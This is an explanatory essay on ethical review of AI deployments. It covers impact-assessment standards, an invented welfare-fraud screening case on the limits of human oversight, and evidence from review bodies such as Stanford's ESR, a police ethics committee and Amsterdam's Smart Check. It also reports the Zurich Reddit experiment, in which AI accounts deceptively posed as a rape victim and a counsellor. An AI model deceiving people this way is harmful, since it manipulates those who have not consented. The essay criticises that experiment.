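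The other list is ISO/IEC 42005, a standard published in May 2025 on AI impact assessment for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that organisations don't need certification to use it. Much of the standard concerns procedure, such as who carries out the assessment, when, and who approves it. According to *Impact Matters!* (2026), the standard gives guidance on the topics an assessment should include, whereas UNESCO's tool sets out questions.

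Many items on both lists are work for auditors or lawyers. An auditor can best answer UNESCO's question about whether the system is less accurate for some groups, and a lawyer can check whether written agreements cover data from outside suppliers. The standard doesn't replace the auditor either. When the American standards agency NIST matched the standard's clauses to its own framework for AI risk, it found no counterpart to the step in which an organisation chooses and applies suitable metrics.

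Six subjects remain that neither a legal opinion nor a test result can settle:

| Subject | UNESCO's questions | Coverage in the ISO/IEC standard |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and alternatives | Did the team consider options without an algorithm, and why does it prefer AI? | Purpose, intended uses and unintended uses |
| Who gains and who bears the risk | Who needs the system most, and who has the least power to influence it? | Benefits and harms, for people directly affected and for others |
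| Consent and dignity | Do people actively consent to the use of their data? Could the system affect their dignity? | Privacy and fairness |
| Contestability | Can people appeal a decision, and does anyone tell them how? | Accountability and transparency |
| Staff and institutions | Does the system replace people, and how does the organisation keep their knowledge? | Unwanted job losses, with labour representatives among those who can contribute |
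| Conditions for stopping | Which extreme cases would require stopping the system immediately? | Thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, with extra approval |

The lists agree most closely on purpose and on who is affected. The standard is more general on the other subjects. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the British edition, has headings for a system's purpose and uses but none for alternatives. CMS's account of the impacts to assess doesn't mention consent, dignity or appeals. An organisation could probably follow the standard without comparing its software with alternatives such as hiring more staff.

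UNESCO says nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and a person must make the final decision if the effects are hard to reverse or a life is at stake. But most of the questions in its questionnaire come with no standard for judging the answers. If an official replies that the team considered other options and found AI faster, UNESCO does not tell reviewers whether that is good enough. Green's test and China's Measures are stricter about alternatives, which the EU's Article 27 does not cover.

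Reviewers should also check whether people can freely refuse consent. Someone who needs a benefit payment to cover the rent will tick almost any box on the application form, so reviewers should find out what happens to a person who refuses and whether that person can still get the payment another way. If not, the office shouldn't count the tick as consent and needs some other justification for using the data.

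The questions about staff concern safety as well as fairness to employees. UNESCO asks how much the people who used to do the task took part in developing and training the system. If an office replaces its experienced fraud investigators with software, it may lose the only people who could tell when the software is wrong.

### An invented case: screening benefit claims

This example and its figures are invented. A benefits office wants to use software to look for fraud, so it tests the software on 20,000 old claims that investigators have already checked in full. The software flags 280 of the 400 fraudulent claims and 980 of the 19,600 honest ones. The office expects next year's claims to be similar. It plans to hold back payment on every flagged claim until one of two caseworkers has checked it, and the caseworkers have 300 hours between them for this.

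The caseworkers have about 14 minutes for each of the 1,260 flags. A proper check takes 45 minutes, because it involves comparing bank records and phoning an employer. In 14 minutes a caseworker may catch an obvious mistake, such as a mix-up between two people with the same name. But only 22% of the flags are right, and a caseworker who seldom finishes a check may not realise how many are wrong. The caseworkers never see the 120 fraudulent claims that the software missed.

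The **auditor** finds that the software catches 70% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. It classifies 94.5% of all claims correctly, a figure the supplier would probably advertise, although software that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. The auditor also compares groups and finds that the software wrongly flags 10% of the 3,920 honest claims from people with irregular working hours, compared with 3.75% of other honest claims. These people make up 20% of honest claimants but 40% of those wrongly flagged (392 of 980).

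The audit also shows that flagging helps find fraud. Caseworkers who properly checked 400 flagged claims could expect to find about 89 frauds, compared with about eight in 400 claims picked at random.

The lawyer checks whether the law allows the office to use the data and delay payments, and whether claimants will receive notice and a right of appeal. Suppose the country's discrimination law doesn't protect people with irregular hours, and the lawyer finds the plan lawful.

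The ethical reviewer can use all of this without repeating the test or the legal research, but needs to compare the caseworkers' hours with the auditor's figures. This comparison reveals a problem with the plan for human oversight.

### Reviewing the oversight plan

Under the office's plan, a caseworker will check every flag. Properly checking all 1,260 flags would take 945 hours, and the 300 hours available are enough for only 400. If the caseworkers chose those 400 at random, about 669 honest claimants would not get a proper check. The auditor could miss this problem by testing only the software, and the lawyer could miss it because the file shows a trained person with the power to override.

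Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the ability. A trial of the overseers themselves would reveal more about this problem than an ordinary checklist, which may miss it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of checklist items: the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. The benefits office could tick all three and still give its caseworkers 14 minutes per flag.

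Even before such a trial, reviewers can divide the available hours by the expected number of flags to see how much time there is for each one. This takes a minute, and the office can't easily dispute the result. Reviewers should also look at the caseworker's screen. If it shows a risk score but no reasons and no payslips, the caseworker can only accept the score or guess.

An overseer's formal authority to override a system may mean little if every override needs a manager's signature. UNESCO asks which people can override the system, whether anyone monitors them, and how quickly the organisation can take that power away. It also asks whether the system can make decisions that the people in charge lack the expertise to criticise or change. These questions are useful, but none covers how many minutes an overseer has or how often overseers disagree with the system.

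Incentives are easy to overlook because they are usually in a different document from the oversight plan. If an office judges its caseworkers by the money they recover, a caseworker who spends 45 minutes clearing an honest claimant gets no credit for it. Reviewers should ask for the performance targets as well as the plan.

Once the system is running, the record of overrides becomes the best evidence. Since 980 of the 1,260 flags are wrong, caseworkers who judged every flag correctly would override 78% of them. If they overrode only 10%, or 126 flags, then even if every override was correct, they upheld the flags on 854 honest people. A rate near 78% would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't show that they had cleared the right people. To find out, the office could have a second person fully check 40 randomly chosen flags. That would take 30 hours, a tenth of the time set aside for the year's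 checks, which is a lot for a small office but less of a burden than discovering the problem in court.

Before launch, there is no log of how often people override the system, so reviewers have to approve the oversight plan partly on trust. They can reduce the risk by writing down the override rate they expect and comparing it with the logged rate after a few months.

### What nobody can calculate

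To fix its oversight plan, the office could employ just over six caseworkers instead of two, at the current 150 hours each, or it could have the software flag only the 400 most suspicious claims, though it would then miss more fraud.

Even if the agency hired the caseworkers and they checked every flag properly, the software would still delay payments to 980 honest people, or 3.5 for every fraud it catches. Some of them would borrow money or fall behind on rent while they waited. An auditor can count these people and a lawyer can say whether the delay is legal, but neither can say how many honest claimants it is acceptable to delay to stop one dishonest one.

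The burden on people with irregular hours raises a similar problem. The office could require stronger evidence before flagging their claims, so that it flagged only 3.75% of the honest ones, or 147 instead of 392. Suppose the auditor calculates that the software would then miss 30 more frauds. A reviewer has to weigh 245 fewer honest people under suspicion against 30 more missed frauds, and decide whether it is fair to apply different standards to different claimants. Sensible people with the same figures could reach different conclusions.

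Reviewers can sometimes make the choice easier by changing the plan. If the office paid flagged claims on time and checked them afterwards, an honest claimant would face some questions but wouldn't miss the rent. The office would lose the payments it couldn't recover from people who had cheated, but it may well decide that this is worth it. The auditor and the lawyer had no particular reason to suggest this option, because the original plan was lawful and the payment rule isn't part of the software.

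### Is this only the reviewers' opinion?

One objection is that the office has replaced its own opinion with that of a few reviewers. A different panel might have approved the original plan, so the claimants' rent would depend on who happened to be on the board that month.

There is some evidence that reviewers judge similar projects differently. Two ethicists who reviewed the same proposal about videos of young girls agreed on only three issues. Mantelero's guidance note for EU-funded research includes a disclaimer that it is "quite plausible" that reviewers will assess very similar projects differently. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes eleven pilot training sessions, five of them for members of research ethics committees and experts who review EU projects. In the reviewers' exercises, small groups read about a fictional product, such as an AI companion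 for families with children, then chose the most serious issues and picked up to eight measures to deal with them.

Participants in the training noticed different issues depending on their profession. Lawyers quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness and safety. Some groups agreed after comparing their reasoning, and others didn't. Prégent and Grinbaum designed the training themselves and observed it informally, so the sessions can't show how often reviewers disagree. But the pattern is plausible, and it means that choosing a board's members partly determines which issues the board will find.

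One reply from defenders of ethical review is that reviewers must give reasons, which others can check. In the training sessions, facilitators asked participants what would change their minds and whether the same reasoning would hold in different circumstances. Anyone who wanted to abandon a project had to explain why the available measures wouldn't be enough. This requirement existed partly because beginners tended to jump from "this system might be biased" to "nobody should use it".

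In the benefits case, one reviewer might reject the plan because honest people would miss their rent, while another might accept it because fraud takes money from everyone else. If both say that on-time payments would change their minds, they disagree much less than it seemed. Reasons don't guarantee a good decision, since people can argue well for a prejudice, but the office can respond to them more usefully than to an unexplained "no".

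Reviewers can also involve the people affected. UNESCO asks teams to decide which groups to consult, how much their views will influence the project, and what might stop them from taking part. Claimants know how long they can manage without a payment, which is probably the most important fact in the case and is missing from the office's data. But claimants may disagree with one another. The software would leave 95% of honest claimants alone, and many of them might be glad to see it catch cheats. Reviewers therefore need to hear separately from people with irregular hours, and to explain what they did with the answers.

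The third reply is that precedent keeps a board consistent, though consistent decisions can still be wrong. If the board approved the original plan and later refused similar software for business tax refunds, it would have to identify a relevant difference or change one of the decisions. But if it has always ignored people with irregular hours, it will ignore them again by following precedent.

These replies make the judgement less arbitrary but don't make it a matter of fact. The critics also face the problem that someone has to judge how suspicious a claim must look before the software flags it. If no reviewer considers this, the office will probably use the supplier's default setting, and an engineer who has never met a claimant will have decided how many honest people's claims to delay. This is a good argument for setting the threshold openly, but not for leaving it to an expert board.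 Green would say that elected representatives should make the choice.

### When to review again

The board's answer holds only while the facts stay roughly the same. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment, including changes to the system's intended use, users, data, performance or operating setting, and changes to the law. The organisation should complete the new assessment before it makes the change.

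The last instruction works for changes that the organisation chooses, such as a new version of the software, but some changes happen without a decision by the organisation. If fraud in the invented benefits office fell from 400 claims to 200 and the software's two error rates stayed the same, it would flag 140 of the frauds and 990 honest claims, so only about one flag in eight would be right. An auditor who measured the error rates again would find no change, although the case for using the software would be much weaker.

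| Change | Example in the benefits office | What the board could require |
|---|---|---|
| New use | Managers want to screen housing claims as well | A new review before they start |
| New version | The supplier retrains the software | A new audit, and a review if error rates rise for any group |
| Fewer staff | One caseworker leaves, so each flag gets 7 minutes | Fewer flags immediately, and a review of the oversight plan |
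| Different claims | Fraud falls by half | A review of whether the software is still worthwhile |
| Unexpected overrides | Caseworkers override 10% of flags instead of 78% | A full check of a sample of flags |
| Serious harm | Honest claimants wait more than four weeks for payment | Payment at once, with the checks to follow |

UNESCO separates extreme cases that call for stopping a system immediately from cases that call for an investigation, and wants the team to set and justify a time limit for fixing the problems in the second group. The board should agree on what belongs in each group, and on the time limit, before launch, because managers who have come to depend on the software will find it easier to explain away a bad figure than to switch the system off.

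A board that reviewed every small change would soon have no time for the important ones. The draft standard lists changes in "customer expectations" as one of its triggers, and these expectations shift constantly. ISO/IEC therefore suggests a shorter assessment to decide whether a case needs a full one. This is sensible, but the organisation again decides for itself what counts as high-risk. It has less discretion when the triggers are fixed numbers, such as the four-week limit in the table.

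Regular reviews are still necessary because some problems develop too slowly to set off any alarm. Caseworkers may have a few minutes less for each flag every year as their other duties grow, or claimants may stop appealing because nobody they know has ever won. UNESCO recommends revisiting the assessment at regular intervals after launch but doesn't say how long the intervals should be. A yearly review would be reasonable for the benefits office, with an earlier check after the first few months, once caseworkers have recorded enough overrides to compare with what the board expected.

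## Do reviews change what is built or used?

The reviewers in the invented benefits office could recommend paying flagged claims on time, but the office would still have to do it. Studies of real reviews measure at least four outcomes, and a review can achieve one of them without the others:

| Outcome | Example in the benefits office | What a researcher needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A changed document | The assessment gains a paragraph on people with irregular hours | What the text said before and after the review |
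| A changed design | The office pays flagged claims on time and checks them afterwards | What the plan was before and after, and whether the review caused the change |
| A stopped project | The office gives up the software | Who stopped it, and why |
| Less harm | Fewer honest claimants fall behind on rent | What happened to claimants, and what would have happened without the review |

Most of the evidence on the effects of reviews is about documents and designs, because comparing two documents takes an afternoon, while measuring harm requires following the people affected, perhaps for years.

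### What authors change after an ethics flag

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. A year later they replaced the statement with a checklist. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) briefly summarises earlier research, which found that authors had differed in how they discussed harms and limitations. Research funders had asked about impact for longer, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that their criteria tend to stress public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

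The 2021 conference also had ethics guidelines. The organisers accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. Such a rejection stops publication, but the researchers have usually finished the work by then.

To find out whether criticism changes the research itself, Nishi and colleagues followed papers at another conference, ICLR, which makes all its submissions and reviews public. Reviewers there can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. Of the 2,498 flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the parts the reviewer had objected to in the two versions.

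In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of possible harms. In the remaining 76 papers, or 17%, they had changed their methods or procedures. Some had removed identifying information, obtained consent or restricted access to their data. Others had added safety tests.

The 17% figure could understate the effect of flags. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag left no later version to find. Flags can also be mistaken, and in six of the 25 cases the team read closely, the relevant practice was apparently already in place. But the figure could instead overstate the effect, because some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons, and the study has no comparison group of papers without flags.

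The reviews and replies in those 25 cases suggest why so little changed. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise the paper's score, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers might not notice it. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and that some review take place before researchers collect data.

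### Stanford's review before funding

In 2020 Stanford University began to require an Ethics and Society Review for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The institute doesn't release the money until the researchers complete the review. The reviewers consider harm to society, which an institutional review board has to leave out.

Applicants write at least a page on the main risks of their project and how they will design it to reduce them. Two or more panel members from different fields then comment, and the panel asks for a response if it has concerns. The panel can recommend refusing the grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

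*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel sent back 16: all six for large grants and ten of the 35 for small ones. It eventually supported all 41, partly because it saw refusal as a last resort.

The evidence on design is more encouraging, but it is self-reported. The Stanford Ethics and Society Review surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and heard back from 23 projects. Among respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%.

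Interviews with 16 of the researchers showed a smaller effect, as only four could name a specific part of their project that they had changed. One, an engineer studying well-being in buildings, had made privacy the leading research question. Another had changed how the project worked with local experts. Six more expected the review to affect their projects, but it was too early to say how. One said that the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already finished.

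Some of the promises that satisfied the panel were much stronger than others. A team building AI tutors agreed to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, which made them harder to use as a replacement for teachers. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, and the panel asked how the researchers would deal with the risk that employers would use them for surveillance. The researchers described how they would protect the data and eventually promised to explain the privacy features in all their papers. This may influence other engineers, but it wouldn't prevent an employer from using a similar sensor without those features.

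The panel raised issues that applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 small projects. Researchers also seemed to like the process. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to repeat it, though 37% of those the panel had not asked to revise would go through it again only if required.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They didn't measure what researchers thought before the review, and they had no comparison group. A few people had applied for the grant because it came with an ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The people who designed the review also wrote the evaluation, although outsiders conducted the interviews.

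Stanford HAI (2024) later reported, in a letter to the US National Science Foundation, that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter doesn't give the number of projects that changed, and the review's website still relies on the first-year survey.

The letter describes one project in which the review led to further work. The researchers planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, but someone could also use it to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, but the panel wanted stronger measures. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for more help. The panel then began to develop its own framework for addressing misuse of AI in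 biomedicine.

Bernstein and colleagues planned to check each project again in its annual grant report. If Stanford published the results, outsiders could see how many teams had kept their promises.

### The police committee that published its advice

West Midlands Police, an English force that covers Birmingham, has a data lab that builds tools to predict crime and offending. In 2019 the region's elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, set up a data ethics committee to advise on the lab's projects. Its members include academics, police representatives and members of the public. The committee can advise the force to approve, amend or reject a project, but the chief constable decides. The commissioner publishes most of the committee's papers and minutes.

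Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the committee's effect in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*. They interviewed 26 people (ten committee members, six from the lab or the police and ten representatives of local communities), read the minutes and looked at two of the tools. Marion Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, which is a conflict of interest, though Northumbria University says that other team members carried out the interviews and analysis.

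The committee asked mostly about privacy, bias, data quality and what officers would do with the results. Members often found the last question hard to settle, because the data scientists presenting a tool didn't control how the police would use it. Some interviewees thought the committee focused too much on privacy and discrimination and too little on whether a tool might protect victims.

The best-documented change was to a model that predicts which known offenders will commit seriously harmful crimes over the next two years. The committee worried about using stop-and-search records because police search some groups far more than others. The lab removed records of searches that had found nothing, which Oswald and colleagues confirmed in the lab's briefing papers. A police interviewee said the changes to the data did not make the model less accurate.

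That changed the design, but it may not have made much difference to offenders. The lab's own evaluation in 2022 suggested that the officers who manage offenders rarely used the predictions. Only 38% of the people the model labelled as future high-harm offenders were labelled correctly, although its overall accuracy was 92%. The 38% share had fallen since the first tests, but the committee's minutes record no comment on this.

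The lab has also reopened a question that the committee thought it had dealt with. One member recalled advising that the model should use data only on people the police had charged. The lab later proposed adding data on suspects, arguing that this would make decisions more robust. In June 2024 some members still worried that the change would undermine the presumption of innocence and greatly increase the number of people flagged as high risk.

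The committee also helped to stop a project. A national police programme had developed a model to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers reported a figure of 54%, which the committee repeatedly told them was too low. The developers then found a mistake in the code, and the true figure was much lower. A police interviewee said the police shelved the project partly because of the committee.

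The number of projects that ended overstates the committee's influence, although one member cited it as proof. Minutes from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020) show that the lab had already dropped one flawed project before hearing from the committee, whose members praised the lab and gave no advice. Counting abandoned projects would credit the committee equally for this case and the weapons model.

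The minutes can also understate the committee's influence. One person from the lab or the police told Oswald and colleagues that staff warned coworkers to rethink proposals the committee was likely to dislike. Another complained that finished tools sat unused until the committee gave its permission, which it had no authority to give or withhold. An advisory board can evidently delay a project if staff treat its advice as binding.

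### Where the force did not report back

The committee often didn't know what became of its advice. It kept a list of projects and recommendations, but members described the tracking as imperfect. No public document systematically recorded whether the force had followed each recommendation. The lab sometimes gave an update, usually because somebody had asked, but no rule required it to return to the committee once a tool was in use. One member hoped that the committee knew about every project going ahead, but wasn't certain.

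Oswald and colleagues recommend fixed dates or other triggers for bringing live projects back to the committee. They also suggest that it explain its recommendations better, since the lab sometimes had to work out from the minutes what had worried the members.

Senior officers did not always attend meetings of the West Midlands police ethics committee. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024), the chair asks whether a senior police representative will attend future meetings. Later minutes (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2025) record that by December 2024 the committee had new draft terms of reference, and that the force and the commissioner's office intended to widen its remit and make its advice a formal part of how the force is governed.

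The committee appears to continue as an ethics panel with a broader role. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* covers large language models and policing strategies as well as predictive tools. In December 2025, West Midlands Police was still directing people to the panel's published papers and said four machine learning models were in use.

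Under its new remit, the panel asked in September 2025 how the force would manage access to Microsoft's Copilot and whether officers would get any training, according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper. An assistant chief constable replied that a policy already set out who could use it and for what. About a month later, the force used AI in a report that justified banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match at Aston Villa. The report cited an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. The panel had no means of checking what officers did after it received the assistant chief constable's answer.

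### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam took more precautions with its welfare model than most cities would, and it measured more of the results. In 2019 it began to develop Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. During an investigation, officials can ask applicants for bank records or visit their homes. More than half of investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

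Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also completed a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.

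The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, first saw the plan in late 2021. Its objections led the developers to use fewer variables and to remove age. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop, but the city continued. The council had argued that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

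The developers tested Amsterdam's welfare fraud model on past applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city wanted the same share of each group to face a wrongful investigation, but the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. To correct this, the developers changed how much weight the model gave to different cases in its training data. This largely closed the gap between nationalities, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

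In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. The bias came back in the opposite direction:

| Who chose applications for investigation | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
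| Corrected model, on past applications | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot. Human oversight did not prevent this, although one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision.

Accounts of the model's usefulness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse published its data and method, which makes its account easier to check, although it had to rely on totals that the city calculated. Both sources say the city could not rule out discrimination.

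In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. In April 2024 the council agreed to end the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

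It is hard to say which review stopped Smart Check. The Participation Council had given its advice 20 months earlier, and the city had overruled it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project a few weeks before the decision. The pilot results probably mattered most, because they provided figures to support an objection that officials had already rejected, and a politician would have to defend those figures. But without the earlier criticism and the scandals over other Dutch welfare algorithms, officials might not have looked so carefully for bias or taken it so seriously when they found it.

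Stopping a project can also fail to reduce harm. After the decision, caseworkers again screened applicants, though the city's own data had shown that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times. Applicants may still be better off, since the model was flagging more people, but nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

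### Why almost nobody measures harm

None of these studies shows that a review left people better off. This is hard to show, mainly because researchers would need to know what would have happened without the review. If a board stops a dangerous tool, there is no harm from it to count. If a reviewed tool harms people, it might have harmed more of them without the review.

Comparing reviewed projects with unreviewed ones wouldn't show whether review reduces harm, because organisations send their riskiest projects to review. Those projects could cause more harm than the rest even if the review worked well.

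A fair comparison would assign projects to review at random, but it would have to be large. If 10% of projects caused serious harm without a review and 5% did with one, researchers would need about 430 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Stanford took roughly five years to review 160 proposals, so at that pace the trial would last more than 25 years. Many organisations would also refuse to leave half of their risky projects unreviewed.

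Harm can also occur years after a review and in a different organisation. A university may publish a method that a company turns into a product five years later. The people affected may not know that anyone used AI on them, and no organisation has a duty to find them and report the harm to the original panel. Funders pay for a project over a few years and seldom for a decade of checks afterwards.

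Some of these problems are easier to solve for a public service. The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills could count injuries because hospitals already recorded them, although it tested a risk score rather than an ethics review. A city with several similar welfare projects could randomly assign some to an ordinary review and others to a more demanding one, then compare wrongful investigations and late payments. Every project would be reviewed, and the city would already hold most of the records.

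Until someone does this, changed designs are probably the most useful outcome to track, but they are only a substitute for effects on people. If a board persuades developers to remove a biased variable from a tool that nobody uses, the design improves without affecting anyone's life.

### The boards that researchers can see

The evidence also comes from unusually open organisations. The West Midlands committee was the first of its kind in British policing. Amsterdam gave journalists its code and several versions of its model, after they had spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere. ICLR publishes the papers it rejects, while NeurIPS publishes them only if the authors agree.

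An organisation that lets outsiders watch its reviews probably expects to look reasonably good, just as New York employers may have been more willing to publish bias audits with good results. Publication can also change behaviour, since a police force may hesitate to ignore advice that journalists can read. These are reasons not to assume that a confidential company board changes one design in six, or occasionally stops a project, as more open bodies have. Outsiders often learn about company boards only when the boards fail in public.

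Secrecy could also hide successful reviews. A trusted board inside a company might hear about a bad idea early and end it in a single meeting, leaving no record for researchers to find. Companies could provide evidence of this without revealing their products by publishing how many projects their boards refused or changed and how often managers overruled the boards. Microsoft already counts the sensitive cases its reviewers handle, so it presumably has most of these figures.

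## Who answers when a review is ignored or wrong?

When a reviewed project goes wrong, its managers can say that they consulted experts, and the experts can say that they only gave advice. A precise definition helps to tell whether anyone is accountable. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

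An ethics review involves two such relationships. In the invented benefits office, managers answer to the board for their project. They would have to explain why they still hold back flagged payments, and a bad explanation would need to have consequences, such as losing permission to use the software. The board also has to answer to somebody. If it approves the plan and honest claimants fall behind on rent, someone must be able to ask what the members looked at and replace them if they did the job badly.

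American institutional review boards have legal power over researchers and answer to federal regulators. Jordan (2021), in *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment*, points out that proposals for AI review boards copy the form of these committees but lack the legal authority, delegated by elected legislators, that makes them effective. A company's advisory board can usually ask questions and pass judgement, but it depends on the company to enforce its conclusions.

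### Google's council and Axon's board

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. One member, Kay Coles James, was president of a right-wing think tank, and another ran a drone company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James, citing her past statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed any projects.

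The employees held Google to account for its choice of members, and the episode embarrassed the company. But Google responded by abolishing the council instead of appointing a better one. It could do so because it had created the council on its own terms. The critics won, but Google no longer had an outside check it had promised.

Axon's board lasted three years. In 2019 Axon followed its advice not to put facial recognition on police body cameras. In spring 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 11 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

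The members could penalize Axon only by resigning, and they could do that only once. Their resignations may have helped, although others were also heavily criticizing the plan. Resigning also removed most of the people who had been willing to object, so Axon's next doubtful product would have met less resistance.

### The Reddit experiment in Zurich

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in real arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They had AI accounts join the discussions without telling the participants, the volunteer moderators or Reddit. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed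 to Black Lives Matter, among others.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers used a second AI to guess users' age, race and politics from their old posts. In its instructions, the researchers falsely told this AI that the users had given informed consent.

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan for the experiment in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so following the last piece of advice would have meant redesigning the experiment or dropping it. The researchers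 went ahead anyway. They later apologised for breaking the rule but said the study had been important enough to justify it.

The university told reporters, including Ho (2025) of The Washington Post, that the committee's assessments were not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for the project. The university withheld the researchers' names. The researchers declined to answer 404 Media's questions and referred its reporters to the university, so the people who had argued with the AI accounts had nobody to question.

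Most of the consequences came from elsewhere. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send formal legal demands. The principal investigator received a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university had at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal. The faculty's ethics commission answered the moderators' complaint, and it was apparently the same body that had reviewed the study and failed to stop it.

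The review itself may also have been too weak. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what a committee should check before it lets researchers do without consent:

- The study exposes people only to the sort of risk they face in daily life.
- No other method could answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
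- The researchers tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils. Having a machine pose as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study as low-risk. But Hurst concedes that a reviewer might not have foreseen this, so even a committee with binding powers could have missed it.

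The experiment also had human oversight. The researchers said they read every comment to make sure it was not harmful, yet comments from the invented rape victim and the invented counsellor still appeared. The researchers were checking individual comments for harm, while the main objection was to deceiving people at all.

The faculty committee has promised stricter reviews and more coordination with online communities. Stricter advice won't help much if researchers can still ignore it.

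### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI announced its council on well-being on 14 October 2025. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company says that members give advice and pose questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It also says that individual members helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word messages to parents whose teenager may be in distress. By its own account, OpenAI has therefore followed some advice, although it had little reason to resist advice of this kind.

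The council faced a harder test over a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan on X within hours of the council's launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026 and that the members unanimously objected. They expected users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get past the age check. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

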